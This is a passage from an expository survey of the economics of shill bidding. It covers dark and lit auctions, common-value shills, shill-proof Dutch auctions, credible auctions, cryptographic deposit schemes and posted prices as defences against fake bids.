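The third theorem is that, if the distribution of values is regular, the dark first-price auction with a reserve at the monopoly price is essentially the only optimal dark auction that deters both sides and protects buyers from paying more than their values. The first-price rule stops the seller from raising the winner's payment with a competing bid, and concealing the number of bidders stops the seller from inducing higher bids. This holds even though the seller in Zeng's dark auctions can add fake bidders after seeing every buyer's value.

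This auction clearly passes the test, and the following argument shows why others fail. To deter the buyer with the highest value from creating false identities that imitate all the other bidders, the seller must collect at least the dark first-price bid from that buyer. But any two optimal auctions must charge a buyer with a given value the same on average, so the only way to charge the winner more is to pay some of it back to losers. Zeng rules this out by showing that such payments would break the balance between what buyers with high and low values pay.

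All three requirements are necessary for the result. If losers can be made to pay, the dark all-pay auction also qualifies. If the seller is never informed, the second-price auction with the right reserve also qualifies. If buyers cannot use false names, the seller could run an auction in which the winner's price falls as the number of bidders rises.

Google Ad Manager, Google's system for selling advertising space on websites, is a partial real-world example. Google moved it from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019. Zeng classes the new auction as dark because Google typically does not disclose how many advertisers are bidding. Google has faced lawsuits alleging that it manipulated its advertising auctions in ways that resemble shill bidding, and some of the allegations concern features that only a second-price auction has.

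A seller who has to reveal the number of bidders can remove the temptation to submit fake bids, but at a cost. Under somewhat stricter conditions, Zeng finds that the lit auction with the highest revenue is a posted price.

### Making an item look more valuable

The buyers so far have known what the item is worth to them. When companies bid for an oil lease, the oil is worth about the same to all of them, but each has only an estimate of how much there is. Economists call this a common value. The highest bidder tends to be the one with the most optimistic estimate, a problem known as the winner's curse, so careful bidders allow for it. They also learn from rivals' bids, since a high bid suggests a high estimate, and a fake bid can exploit this. Lamy notes that one of the main legal objections to shill bidding is that it creates a false appearance of competition, which distorts buyers' views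 of what an item is worth.

Suppose two buyers have independent estimates, uniform on 0 to 1, and the item is worth the average of the two estimates to either buyer and nothing to the seller. In an honest second-price auction, each buyer bids their own estimate, because a slightly higher or lower bid changes the outcome only when the rival's bid is almost the same. In that case, the rival's estimate is also almost the same, and so is the item's worth.

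Now suppose the seller enters a fake bid of 0.5. A buyer with an estimate of 0.6 wins and pays 0.5 if the other buyer's estimate is below 0.5. In that case the other buyer's estimate averages 0.25, so on average the item is worth 0.425 and the winner loses 0.075. With private values, a buyer who bids their value v never regrets beating a fake bid, because the price is always below v.

If the buyers trust the seller, the fake bid raises expected revenue from 1/3 to 5/12, just as it does with private values. The buyers' combined expected gain falls from 0.167 to 0.021.

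If the buyers expect the fake bid, the seller does worse than in an honest auction. A buyer with estimate x who beats only the fake bid can infer that the other buyer's estimate is lower. For a buyer who is just willing to compete, the item is then worth 3x/4 on average, so paying 0.5 makes sense only if x is at least 2/3. Buyers with lower estimates drop out, and expected revenue falls to 0.309.

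If no buyer bids between 1/2 and 2/3, the seller would raise the fake bid to just under 2/3, since this loses no sales. Buyers were therefore wrong to expect a fake bid of 1/2. A seller who could promise to use only an announced reserve would set it at 0.3 and earn 0.36. But once buyers believed the promise, the seller could earn 0.417 with a secret fake bid of 1/2, so the promise is not credible without some way of enforcing it.

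### Sellers who would rather be unable to cheat

Lamy (2009), in *The Shill Bidding Effect versus the Linkage Principle*, analyzes this problem in a general model by Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber. Buyers' estimates in this model are affiliated, which roughly means that a high estimate for one buyer makes high estimates for the others more likely. Without fake bids, the second-price auction in this model earns at least as much as the first-price auction, and an open ascending auction earns at least as much as either.

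The reason is called the linkage principle. In a first-price auction, what the winner pays depends only on their own estimate. In a second-price auction, it also depends on the runner-up's estimate, which tends to be high when the winner's is high. This reduces the profit a buyer makes from a high estimate. An ascending auction links the price to the other losing buyers' estimates as well.

Lamy finds that a seller's inability to commit to staying out of the bidding offsets this advantage of the second-price auction and can reverse the usual ranking. Buyers know that a fake bid, which contains no information about the item, may set the price. In *Misbehavior in Common Value Auctions*, Levin and Peck (2023) describe the resulting equilibrium as very complicated, with the seller choosing the fake bid at random. They note that the seller would be strictly better off committing not to use a shill.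 The first-price auction is immune to fake bids in Lamy's model, where the seller cannot inflate the number of buyers.

Chakraborty and Kosmopoulou (2004), in *Auctions with shill bidding*, reach a similar conclusion for sellers in a simpler common-value model. All buyers know the probability that a shill is present, and each receives one of two possible signals about the item's worth. Sellers who use shills end up worse off, as do buyers, and the total gain from trade falls. Any outside measure that makes shill bidding harder therefore raises the sellers' revenue. Only the auctioneer could gain, so the party best placed to stop shill bidding may have no reason to do so.

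In *The Effect of Shill Bidding upon Prices*, Kosmopoulou and De Silva (2007) ran laboratory common-value auctions in which the seller could bid. Their results were consistent with the prediction that sellers' profits fall on average when bidders know this is possible. They also found that shill bidding can reduce the winner's curse, perhaps because wary bidders bid less. Shill bidding could therefore protect inexperienced bidders from overpaying, although warning them about the winner's curse would be a simpler way to do so.

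At least one argument for secret seller participation does not depend on deceiving anyone. Daniel Vincent showed in 1995 that a seller in a second-price auction might want to keep the reserve secret even though buyers know there is one. A high announced reserve drives away buyers with low estimates, and the remaining buyers then learn less from the bidding. A secret reserve encourages more buyers to take part, which can raise revenue through the linkage principle.

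### Open auctions with unsuspecting buyers

Unlike Lamy, Levin and Peck study a case in which buyers do not suspect a shill at all. The auction is open and ascending, and everyone can see when each bidder drops out. The seller has an estimate of the item's worth, can keep the item if it does not sell, and secretly controls one of the bidders. Levin and Peck consider this case realistic only for a seller with a reputation for honesty.

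Suppose the item is worth the average of three estimates, one from the seller and one from each of two buyers, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The seller's estimate is 0.4, and the buyers' are 0.4 and 0.9. Both buyers think there are three genuine bidders.

1. The buyer with the lower estimate drops out at a price of 0.4, which is what the item would be worth if all three estimates were 0.4.
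2. The other buyer works out that the first one's estimate was 0.4. But the shill is still bidding, so the buyer assumes that the shill's estimate could be as high as their own. On that assumption, the item is worth (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.733, and the buyer will stay in until the price reaches that level.
3. The shill imitates a bidder with an estimate of 0.8 and drops out at (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4)/3 = 0.667.

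The buyer pays 0.667 for an item worth 0.567. If the shill had dropped out together with the first buyer, the price would have been 0.4.

The seller's choice of 0.8 follows from a rule that Levin and Peck (2019), in *Misbehavior in Common-Value Auctions*, an earlier draft of the same work, derive for items worth the average of the estimates. If the seller's estimate is s, the shill should imitate a bidder with estimate t, where

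t = s + 2(1 − G(t))/g(t)

Here G(t) is the probability that the remaining buyer's estimate is below t, given what the seller has seen, and g is its density. The 2 appears because a buyer with a slightly higher estimate also assumes the shill's estimate is slightly higher, so the price they will pay rises twice as fast. With uniform estimates, (1 − G(t))/g(t) is 1 − t, and the rule becomes t = (s + 2)/3. If the last genuine rival drops out at an estimate above this t, the shill drops out immediately afterwards.

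The strategy can fail. If the higher of the two buyers' estimates had been 0.7, that buyer would have dropped out at 0.6 and left the seller with an item worth 0.5. The seller accepts this risk for the same reason that a seller facing private-value buyers sets a reserve above their own value for the item.

### Do these results apply to sealed bids?

To compare open and sealed bidding, Levin and Peck use a sealed format they call the Sophi auction, which nobody currently uses. Each bidder submits an estimate, and the highest one wins. The price is what the item would be worth if the winner's estimate equaled the second-highest one and all the others were correct. If nobody cheats, the winner and the price are the same as in the ascending auction.

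A seller with a shill strictly prefers the ascending auction to the sealed version unless the seller's own estimate is already the highest possible. In the sealed version, the seller must choose the fake bid without knowing when the other bidders would have dropped out. More generally, a cheater does at least as well in an open auction as in an equivalent sealed one, because in the open one they can follow the same plan or adapt it to what they see.

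The difference between the two auctions can be small. In the example above, a seller with an estimate of 0.4 who uses the best fake bid can expect 0.504 from the ascending auction and 0.503 from the sealed one, compared with 0.467 from keeping the item. The fake bid in the sealed auction, about 0.81, is almost the same as in the ascending one. A seller can therefore deceive trusting buyers about an item's worth without an open auction, although watching the bidding helps.

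With private values, watching the bids can give the seller no advantage. Levin and Peck note that if the values are independent, a blind seller with a shill gains as much from a sealed second-price auction as from an ascending one. This fits the earlier finding that, for a regular distribution, the seller learns nothing from the bidding that would change the best reserve. If private values are affiliated, the seller strictly prefers the ascending auction, because the prices at which some buyers drop out help the seller predict how much the last one will pay.

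Zeng extends the case for the dark first-price auction to buyers whose estimates are linked and whose values depend on each other's information. The extension adds two conditions. If the item sells, it must go to the bidder with the highest estimate, and adding a bidder with a lower estimate must not cancel the sale. Among dark auctions that meet these conditions and protect buyers from losses, essentially only the first-price auction deters fake bids by both the seller and the buyers.

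This protection doesn't necessarily reduce revenue, even though the linkage principle usually favors the second-price auction. In a dark auction, a buyer who wins with a high estimate learns that there were probably fewer rivals than expected. Revealing the number of bidders could lower the price for buyers with high estimates, so concealing it can help the seller. Zeng reports that either auction can earn more, depending on which effect is stronger.

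## Auction formats in which the seller gains nothing from fake bids

The dark first-price auction deters fake bids by hiding the number of bidders. In open auctions, the order of moves matters as much as the payment rule. Komo and colleagues study which formats leave a seller with nothing to gain from fake bids. Their model has a fixed number of bidders, each either a real buyer or a shill who works for the seller, and real buyers cannot tell which is which. Real buyers' values are private, independent, and drawn from the same regular distribution.

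An auction is weakly shill-proof if it has an equilibrium in which shills never make a serious bid, because bidding would not raise the seller's average revenue. It is strongly shill-proof if shills would not bid seriously even when the seller knew every buyer's value.

The English (ascending) auction with the monopoly price as its reserve is weakly but not strongly shill-proof. As shown earlier, a seller who learns about buyers only from the rising price never wants to push it up. But a seller who knew every buyer's value would keep a shill bidding until the price was just below the highest value.

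### The Dutch auction

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody claims the item. A buyer has to decide how far to let the price fall, which is the same problem as choosing a bid in a first-price auction.

In a descending-price auction, even a seller who knows every bidder's value gains nothing from a shill. A shill can only claim the item as the price falls, which ends the auction and leaves the seller with the item and no money.

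Komo and colleagues prove that the Dutch auction with the monopoly price as its reserve is the only public auction that is both optimal and strongly shill-proof. Public means that each bidder sees all earlier moves. The argument has two steps:

1. The winner must pay an amount that depends only on their own bid. If it also depended on the other bids, consider a case where the winner is the only real buyer. The shills would choose whichever bids made the winner pay most.
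2. In every format except the Dutch auction, there is some point at which a bidder can show interest without ending the auction. In a public, optimal auction, this either raises the price that later bidders must beat or makes them expect more competition and shade less. For some combination of values, a shill who shows interest therefore raises revenue.

Suppose bidders in a first-price auction take turns calling out one bid each. The last bidder needs only to beat the highest earlier bid or meet the reserve. If the last bidder is the only real buyer, an earlier fake bid acts as a reserve, so a seller who does not know the buyer's value gains nothing from a fake bid above the monopoly price. But a seller who knows that the value is 0.9 can earn almost 0.9.

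The Dutch auction is unique only when bidding is public. In a sealed first-price auction, fake bids do not help even a seller who knows every bidder's value, because nobody sees them. The result also assumes a fixed number of bidders. A seller who can register invented bidders before a Dutch auction starts can make buyers claim the item earlier, just as in a lit first-price auction.

Buyers' values must also be independent. Komo and colleagues note that values in art auctions may be strongly correlated, in which case an auctioneer who invents bids may not be making a mistake. A seller who holds several auctions may also have a reason to invent bids, because a high price in one may attract interest in the next. Komo and colleagues doubt that any auction design could remove that incentive entirely.

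### Promising to sell at any price

Some sellers want the item to go to the buyer who values it most, even at a low price. Unsold fish, for instance, spoil and cost money to throw away. An English auction with no reserve sells to that buyer if the seller is honest. But a shill who bids up to the monopoly price raises average revenue and sometimes leaves the item unsold. A Dutch auction with no reserve earns as much on average as an honest English one, and a shill can only reduce that revenue, so buyers can believe the seller's promise to sell.

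Komo and colleagues show that other public formats can rule out profitable shill bidding for every regular distribution of values only if they turn into a Dutch auction whenever every value is below the monopoly price. Fish auctions in Honolulu and Sydney work roughly this way. The auctioneer opens at an intermediate price, which rises if somebody bids and falls if nobody does. Komo and colleagues do not say that the markets adopted the format to prevent shill bidding. In a summary of the work, Roughgarden offers resistance to shill bidding as an explanation for why Dutch auctions are so popular in sales on blockchains, where sellers can easily bid under other names.

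### The three-way limit

Buyers in a Dutch auction bid below their true values, and the auction can take many rounds. A seller might prefer an auction in which each buyer submits one bid and can safely bid their true value. Komo and colleagues prove that no optimal auction of this kind is even weakly shill-proof. The table shows what the standard formats achieve when the reserve is the monopoly price.

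| Auction | One move per bidder | Truthful | Weakly shill-proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sealed first-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| English | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dutch | No | No | Yes (also strongly) |

To see why no auction has all three properties, consider a real bidder who is not the last to move.

1. Everyone who moves later might be a shill. If their bids affected what this bidder pays after winning, the shills would choose the bids that made the payment highest. So the payment cannot depend on later bids.
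2. If the auction is truthful, the winner's payment cannot depend on their own bid either, because the bidder would choose whichever winning bid cost least.
3. The payment can therefore depend only on earlier bids. A bidder whose value is higher than those bids would enter the highest bid allowed, since this makes winning more likely without raising the price. Bidding their true value is then no longer the best choice.

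The proof leaves out the last bidder because the seller can make that person a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which is truthful and which later shills cannot change. The limit holds even if the distribution is not regular.

Komo and colleagues describe an auction that starts as an English auction and, once the price reaches a set level, ends with sealed second-price bids from everyone still in. To exploit the sealed stage, a shill must stay in until it begins, and may be left with the item if all the real buyers drop out just before. For some distributions of buyers' values with few very high values, this risk outweighs the possible gain. The combined auction can then take a tiny fraction of the rounds that a full English auction would need.

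### What the seller must be able to see

The three-way limit seems to contradict an earlier result that a blind seller gains nothing from a fake bid in a sealed second-price auction if the distribution is regular and the reserve is the monopoly price. That auction is optimal and truthful, and each bidder moves only once.

Komo and colleagues assume that shills know which bidders are shills and see every earlier move, even when real buyers see nothing. They consider this reasonable because bids that look simultaneous to buyers usually arrive one at a time, and the seller can look at them.

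Suppose two buyers with uniformly distributed values bid in a sealed second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, and the seller can enter a fake bid after seeing some of the bids.

| Bids the seller has seen | Best fake bid | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | None that helps | 5/12 |
| The first buyer's only | Just under it, if it is above 1/2 | 6/12 |
| Both | Just under the higher one, if it is above 1/2 | 7/12 |

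In the middle row, the first buyer's value is above 1/2 half the time. The seller then always receives almost that value, which averages 3/4. The other half of the time, the seller does best to leave the reserve at 1/2, and earns 1/4 on average. The seller's average revenue is therefore 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. A single bid that the seller can read early is enough to make cheating profitable.

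### Auctioneers who misreport bids

All bidders who see a shill bid see the same bid. An auctioneer who deals with bidders privately can do more, such as telling each of them something different. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) imagine an auctioneer who runs the auction by telephone, calling one bidder at a time. Each bidder learns only what the auctioneer tells them, whether they won, and what they pay.

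An auctioneer can break the rules undetected as long as what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. For example, a buyer who bids $100 in a second-price auction and is charged $99 cannot prove that the auctioneer made up the $99 bid, because another bidder might have made it. Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot profit on average from breaking the rules in this way.

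This definition also covers cheating without fake bids. For example, a middleman can ask a seller for a price, quote the buyer a higher one and keep the difference, because neither sees the price the other was given.

Akbarpour and Li study auctions in which only the winner pays and bidders' private values are drawn independently from a regular distribution. Under these assumptions, the first-price auction is the only optimal sealed-bid auction that is credible. Under some further technical conditions, the ascending auction is the only optimal auction that is both credible and truthful. It remains credible when run by telephone because an auctioneer who invents a bid above the reserve risks the last real bidder hanging up.

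For optimal auctions, Komo and colleagues prove that strong shill-proofness implies credibility, which in turn implies weak shill-proofness. An English auction with a sealed finish is weakly shill-proof but not credible, because a shill must take risks to reach the sealed stage, whereas the auctioneer can wait until two real buyers reach it and then overstate the lower bid. The three-way limit on shill-proof auctions therefore generalizes a limit that Akbarpour and Li found for credible ones.

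The first-price auction's credibility also depends on buyers knowing the reserve. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) studies sellers whose cost, the least they would accept for the item, is private. A seller with a higher cost should set a higher reserve, so buyers cannot tell whether the reserve they hear is the right one.

In one example, each of two buyers values the item at $1 or $2 with equal probability, and the seller's cost is $0 or $0.70. The best reserve is $1 for the low-cost seller and $2 for the high-cost one. With a reserve of $1, a buyer with the high value bids about $1.67. A low-cost seller who has received this bid can call the other buyer and claim that the reserve is $2. Half the time the other buyer pays $2, and otherwise the seller still has the first bid. The seller therefore receives $1.83 on average, compared with $1.67 for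 an honest seller.

Once the first buyer expects this, they bid less, and the seller is worse off. In this example, the seller could avoid the problem by always setting a reserve of $2, which earns a low-cost seller just as much. But when values and costs can be any number between 0 and 1, Banchio and colleagues prove that no sealed-bid auction is both optimal and credible.

They also find that the Dutch auction can lose its credibility. If the earlier buyers have declined, the seller may offer the last one a lower reserve while pretending that many others are still interested. The English auction remains credible because the seller can always return to the first buyer and let the two compete, which earns more than quoting the second buyer an inflated price. Publicly announcing the reserve makes the first-price auction credible again, unless the seller makes a deal with a bidder beforehand.

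### Sealing the bids against the seller

One way to stop the seller in a second-price auction from reading the bids and then adding a fake one is to keep the bids unreadable until it is too late to add more. Cryptographic commitments can do this. Each bidder sends a coded message that reveals nothing about the bid, and later sends a key that decodes it. Once the message is sent, the bidder cannot change the bid.

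Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, begin with a simple version of their auction. Each bidder sends a commitment to a bid, and the auctioneer forwards it to all the others. The bidders then reveal their bids, and the second-price rule with the best reserve decides the result. If everyone had to reveal their bids, the seller would have to choose fake bids without seeing the real ones, and the fake bids would have no more effect than a higher reserve.

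But nobody can force a bidder to open a bid. Connections fail, and an attacker could commit and then disappear, so the auction cannot wait forever. Restarting would be worse, because the seller has now seen some of the bids. Ignoring unopened bids makes fake bids profitable again. Suppose the only real buyer's value is $1 or $2 with equal probability. An honest seller earns $1 on average. A seller who commits to a fake bid of $2 can open it if the buyer bid $2 and leave it sealed if the buyer bid $1, earning $1.50 on average. A seller who commits to fake bids at many prices can open only those below the top real bid and collect almost all of the winner's value.

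Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine anyone who leaves a bid unopened and give the money to the winner. With a fine of $1 in this example, the seller still gets $2 from a $2 buyer. When the buyer bids $1, the seller either opens the fake bid and loses the sale or hides it and pays the $1 back as a fine. The average is again $1, so the seller gains nothing by cheating. Bidders can pay the fine in advance as a deposit and get it back when they open their bids.

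### How large the deposit must be

If values cannot exceed some maximum, a deposit larger than that maximum always makes fake bids unprofitable, because the seller would lose more by hiding a bid than any sale could bring in. Ferreira and Weinberg show that a much smaller deposit, equal to the monopoly price, is enough if the distribution has a monotone hazard rate, meaning that f(v)/(1 − F(v)) never falls as v rises, as with uniform and exponential distributions. Under this condition, the virtual value φ(v) rises at least as fast as v.

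The proof uses Myerson's finding that the average revenue of a truthful auction equals the winner's average virtual value φ. Suppose the seller has a fake bid above a buyer's value v but wants to sell to that buyer. The seller must hide the fake bid and lose a deposit equal to the monopoly price r. The buyer pays at most v, so the seller keeps at most v − r. Since φ is zero at r and rises at least as fast as v, v − r is at most φ(v), which is what a sale to that buyer is worth on average in an honest auction.

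Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, show that no smaller deposit works for every such distribution. Suppose the only real buyer's value has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the chance that it exceeds v is e⁻ᵛ and the monopoly price is 1. An honest seller earns e⁻¹, or 0.37. Let the deposit be c, and let the seller commit to a fake bid of 1 + d and hide it only when the buyer's value is between 1 and 1 + d. The seller's average gain is

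d e^(−(1+d)) − c(e⁻¹ − e^(−(1+d)))

For any deposit below 1, this is highest at d = 1 − c, where it is positive. With a deposit of 0.5, a fake bid of 1.5 raises the seller's revenue by about 11%. With a deposit of 0.9, the best single fake bid adds only 0.5%, so a deposit slightly below the monopoly price does little harm here.

Distributions with more very high values need larger deposits. If the chance of a value above v is 1/(1 + v)², the monopoly price is still 1, but φ rises only half as fast as v. With ten bidders, the deposit required under Ganesh and Zhang's formula is then about 78, provided all messages go through a public ledger. Few buyers would lock up 78 times the monopoly price to bid.

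For some regular distributions, no deposit is large enough to deter fake bids. Ferreira and Weinberg's example is a single buyer whose chance of having a value above v is 1/v, for every v above 1. Any single price then earns 1 on average, because a price ten times as high sells one tenth as often. Suppose the deposit is 10 and the seller commits to fake bids of 90, 810 and 7,290. If the buyer's value is below 90, the seller opens all three and does not sell. Otherwise the seller opens only the fake bids below the buyer's value. On average, the buyer pays 2.78 and the seller loses 0.21 in deposits, leaving 2.57. Adding more fake bids in the same pattern raises this average without limit. The gain depends on rare sales, since the item sells in only one auction in 90.

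In 2022, Essaidi and colleagues proposed a remedy that, according to Ganesh and Zhang, works for every distribution. Bidders commit to their bids as before, but the price then rises in large steps, perhaps doubling each time, and bidders must add to their deposits to stay in, so hiding a high fake bid costs more than hiding a low one. The auction takes more than two rounds but far fewer than an ordinary English auction.

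### Deposits without a reserve price

The argument for a deposit equal to the monopoly price relies on the auction already having the best reserve. Milionis, Hirsch and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Single-Item NFT Auction Mechanism Design*, consider auctions without that reserve. An NFT is a unique digital item recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. In their design, a program on the blockchain holds the item and the deposits and applies the second-price rule. It removes the deposits of unopened bids, so neither the seller nor any bidder gets them.

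They assume that the seller sees every real bid before deciding which fake ones to open. A fake bid of s raises the price if exactly one real bid is above s, and costs the deposit L if none is. The seller has no reason to add it if

L × (chance that every real bid is below s) ≥ (average increase in the price)

Suppose n buyers have values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Exactly one value is above the fake bid s with probability n(1 − s)sⁿ⁻¹, and the price then rises by s/n on average, so the overall average increase is (1 − s)sⁿ. Every bid is below s with probability sⁿ, so a deposit L deters the fake bid if L ≥ 1 − s. Deterring every possible fake bid requires a deposit of 1, the highest possible value, however many buyers there are.

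Milionis and colleagues also give a simplified formula in which the deposit can shrink as 1/n, but it does not follow from this condition. When the deposit is too small to deter fake bids, the seller gains less from them as the number of buyers grows. With a deposit of 0.5, the best single fake bid adds 0.019 to revenue with two buyers, but only about 0.00002 with ten.

The condition also assumes that the seller wants to sell in this auction. A seller could instead open a high fake bid, win the item back and keep the deposit. A well-chosen fake bid then acts as a reserve and raises average revenue. The seller also learns the top bid and could rerun the auction with a fake bid just below it.

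To prevent such reruns, the program also takes a fee out of the price of every sale, and nobody in the auction receives it. Milionis and colleagues compare a seller who sells honestly and pays the fee once with one who buys the item back, reruns the auction and pays it twice. If there are n buyers with uniformly distributed values, and they all return and bid as before, a fee of 1/(n + 1) of the price makes the rerun unprofitable on average. Honest sellers also pay this fee, which is a third of the price with two buyers and 9% with ten.

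### Several units and private messages

When the seller has k identical units and each buyer wants one, Ganesh and Zhang prove that a deposit equal to the monopoly price still makes fake bids unprofitable if the distribution of buyers' values has a monotone hazard rate and all commitments and opened bids appear on a public ledger. With one unit, the same deposit works even if the auctioneer sends each buyer private messages. With several units and private messages, it can fail because the seller can hide one fake bid from many buyers and lose only one deposit.

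The counterexample has k units and k buyers, whose values are exponentially distributed with mean 1. The monopoly price and the deposit are both 1.

1. The seller does not tell the buyers about each other. Each buyer instead hears about k − 1 very high fake bids, which seem to take all but one of the units.
2. Each buyer also hears about another fake bid of 1 + d, which seems to compete for the last unit.
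3. The seller shows the fake bid of 1 + d to every buyer whose value is above it. Those buyers pay 1 + d instead of 1.
4. The seller hides it from every buyer whose value is between 1 and 1 + d. They pay 1, as they would in an honest auction.

Each buyer has a value above 1 + d with probability e^(−(1+d)), so a seller who gives up one deposit of 1 gains k × d × e^(−(1+d)) in higher payments. This gain is largest at d = 1, where it equals 0.135k. Cheating is therefore profitable once k reaches 8, when the seller gains 1.08 and loses a deposit of 1.

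Ganesh and Zhang's calculation assumes the seller always loses the deposit. If the seller loses it only when some buyer's value is between 1 and 2, the same plan is profitable when k is at least 6, and it raises revenue by about a third with 100 units. A deposit of k times the monopoly price prevents this, but every real buyer must then deposit that much to bid for one unit.

If buyers want different combinations of goods, no deposit is large enough to deter fake bids, even on a public ledger. Suppose the seller has two goods, A and B, and the only real buyer wants A. The seller invents one bidder who wants B and another who wants both, and commits each to a bid of 2 more than the deposit. If the seller opens both fake bids, the real buyer and the fake bidder for B together beat the fake bidder for both, and the real buyer pays the monopoly price of 1.

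If the real buyer's value is higher than the fake bids, the seller hides the fake bid for B. The real buyer must then beat the fake bid for both goods without help from the bid for B, and pays the deposit amount plus 2. After losing the deposit, the seller keeps 2 instead of 1. This happens less often as the deposit grows. Honest revenue averages 0.37, and hiding the bid adds an average of 0.05 with a deposit of 1 and 0.0009 with a deposit of 5.

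## Fake bids against a posted price

Under a posted price, no bid can change what anyone else pays. Suppose a company sells software licences at r = $10 each and can make as many copies as it likes. Six buyers accept, so it earns $60. If it adds two fake acceptances, the six real buyers still get their licences at $10 each, and revenue is still $60. If a sales platform takes a 10% commission, each fake acceptance costs the company $1.

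Seeing the bids first would not help the company, because no fake bid can change what a real buyer pays. Inflating the number of buyers does not help either if buyers know what the software is worth to them, since a buyer with a private value v above $10 should accept however many others do. Fake purchases can still mislead buyers who are unsure of the software's value, because they might take high sales as a sign of quality.

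With unlimited supply and a known distribution of values, this protection does not lower the seller's expected revenue. A sale to one buyer does not affect a sale to another, so the seller can treat each buyer separately, and no auction would earn more on average than charging the monopoly price. The three-way limit that Komo and colleagues proved concerns a single item, which only one buyer can have.

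### Why safe and truthful rules are so rigid

Shinozaki (2024), in *Shill-proof rules in object allocation problems with money*, asks which other rules are safe from fake bids. In the model, the seller has one or more identical units, each buyer wants at most one, and the set of buyers can vary. A rule is shill-proof here if the seller can never collect more from the real buyers by inventing others, whatever the real buyers' values are. The rule must also be truthful, and a buyer who values the item at zero must neither gain nor lose.

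Shinozaki proves that any such rule gives each buyer a fixed personal price. A buyer who receives a unit pays either that price or nothing, and everyone else pays nothing.

In a truthful auction, the price a buyer faces depends only on the other bids. Suppose a buyer faces a price of $10 when no one else bids.

- If some set of rival bids would raise the price to $12, the seller could invent those rivals when the buyer's value is above $12, and collect $2 more.
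- If some set of rival bids would lower the price to $7, consider a buyer with a value of $8. Alone, this buyer would not buy. The seller could invent the rivals and make a $7 sale.

That leaves a price of $10, a free unit, or no sale. A free unit remains possible because the seller has no reason to submit fake bids that would cause one. If the rule must respect the seller's positive reserve price, it can't give units away, and only ordinary posted prices remain.

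A fixed price does not by itself stop fake bids from paying, because whether the item sells can still depend on the other bids. In one of Shinozaki's examples, the price is always $1 but nothing sells unless at least two buyers bid, so a seller with one real buyer would invent another. Zeng notes a similar incentive in procurement. Some buyers cancel an auction if too few suppliers take part, so a supplier may use shills to make sure it goes ahead.

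In a later version of the paper, Shinozaki closes this gap by finding the rules that no other safe and truthful rule beats on revenue. These are exactly the rules that post a price for each buyer and serve the buyers willing to pay their price, starting with the highest price.

The result assumes that the seller can invent any number of buyers. A seller who fears detection might invent only one, and then other rules can be shill-proof. Shinozaki constructs a rule in which the first buyer's price can be 1/2 or 1/3, depending on two other buyers' values. A seller facing only the first buyer would have to invent both of the others to exploit the rule. But even if the seller can invent only one buyer, no truthful rule that always gives the units to the buyers who value them most is shill-proof. This remains true if truthful bidding only has to be best on average for buyers who know the number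 of bidders. The dark first-price auction avoids the problem because its buyers do not know how many bidders there are.

### Buyers who collude

Real buyers who work together can also change each other's prices. In the earlier two-unit auction, the bids were $10, $8, $5 and $3, and the two winners paid $5 each. If the $5 bidder agrees to bid less than $3, the price falls to $3. The $10 bidder saves $2 and can share it with the $5 bidder, who would have lost anyway.

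Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, look for rules under which no group of t buyers can raise its total gain by lying, even if its members can pay each other. They prove that, for any t of 2 or more, the only such rules are posted prices, where each buyer receives a take-it-or-leave-it offer that nobody else's bid affects.

A posted price passes this test because one member's bid doesn't help the others. For the converse, suppose a buyer with value v bids b instead of v to help a friend. Let x be the buyer's chance of winning.

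1. If no pair can profit, the friend's gain is at most the buyer's loss from lying, which is at most (b − v) × (x(b) − x(v)).
2. Now split the move from v to b into m equal steps. The same limit applies to each step, with a gap of only (b − v)/m between the two bids.
3. Adding up the steps, the friend's total gain is at most (b − v) × (x(b) − x(v))/m. Since m can be as large as we like, the friend cannot gain at all.
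4. The same argument applies to a move from b back to v, so the friend cannot lose either. The buyer's bid therefore has no effect on the friend.

Goldberg and Hartline credit the economist James Schummer with a similar earlier result. Shinozaki (2022), in *Characterizing pairwise strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with money*, finds a related result for one item. If no pair of buyers can benefit from lying, and a buyer who values the item at zero neither gains nor loses, then the rule must set a personal price for each buyer and give the item to the first buyer in a fixed queue who is willing to pay theirs.

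### What a posted price costs the seller

For a single item, a posted price gives up the extra revenue that competition would bring. With n buyers whose values are uniform on 0 to 1, a price of r sells with probability 1 − rⁿ, so expected revenue is r(1 − rⁿ). This peaks when r = (n + 1)^(−1/n).

| Buyers | Best posted price | Expected revenue | Optimal auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.417 |
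| 5 | 0.699 | 0.582 | 0.672 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.715 | 0.818 |

Zeng proves that a seller who reveals the number of bidders may have to accept this cost. The result depends on stricter conditions than Zeng's other theorems about lit auctions. It assumes that the seller can choose the number of fake bidders after seeing the buyers' values and can also control any random draw in the auction. For example, if the rules say to sell half the time, the seller can sell every time, and nobody could tell from the result that the draw was rigged. It also requires that buyers never pay more than their values, whatever the draw.

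Under these conditions, Zeng's fourth theorem states that the lit auction with the highest expected revenue is essentially a posted price. The proof has three main steps:

1. Consider a buyer who is alone. If the payment varied with the draw, the seller would always pick the highest one, so the payment must be fixed. A buyer who pays must therefore always get the item, and all buyers who pay must pay the same price ρ, because otherwise some would imitate those who pay less.
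2. When there are rivals, nobody pays more than they would alone. If they did, the seller could invent the rivals.
3. Revenue is therefore at most ρ, and is zero if every value is below ρ. Posting a price of ρ earns exactly this much.

The price can reflect how many buyers the seller expects but not how many turn up. If the number of buyers follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 3 and their values are uniform, the best posted price is about 0.64 and earns 0.423 on average. A dark first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 earns 0.482, so revealing the number of bidders costs the seller about 12% of revenue. Under the weaker form of either condition, some other lit auctions can earn more than a posted price.

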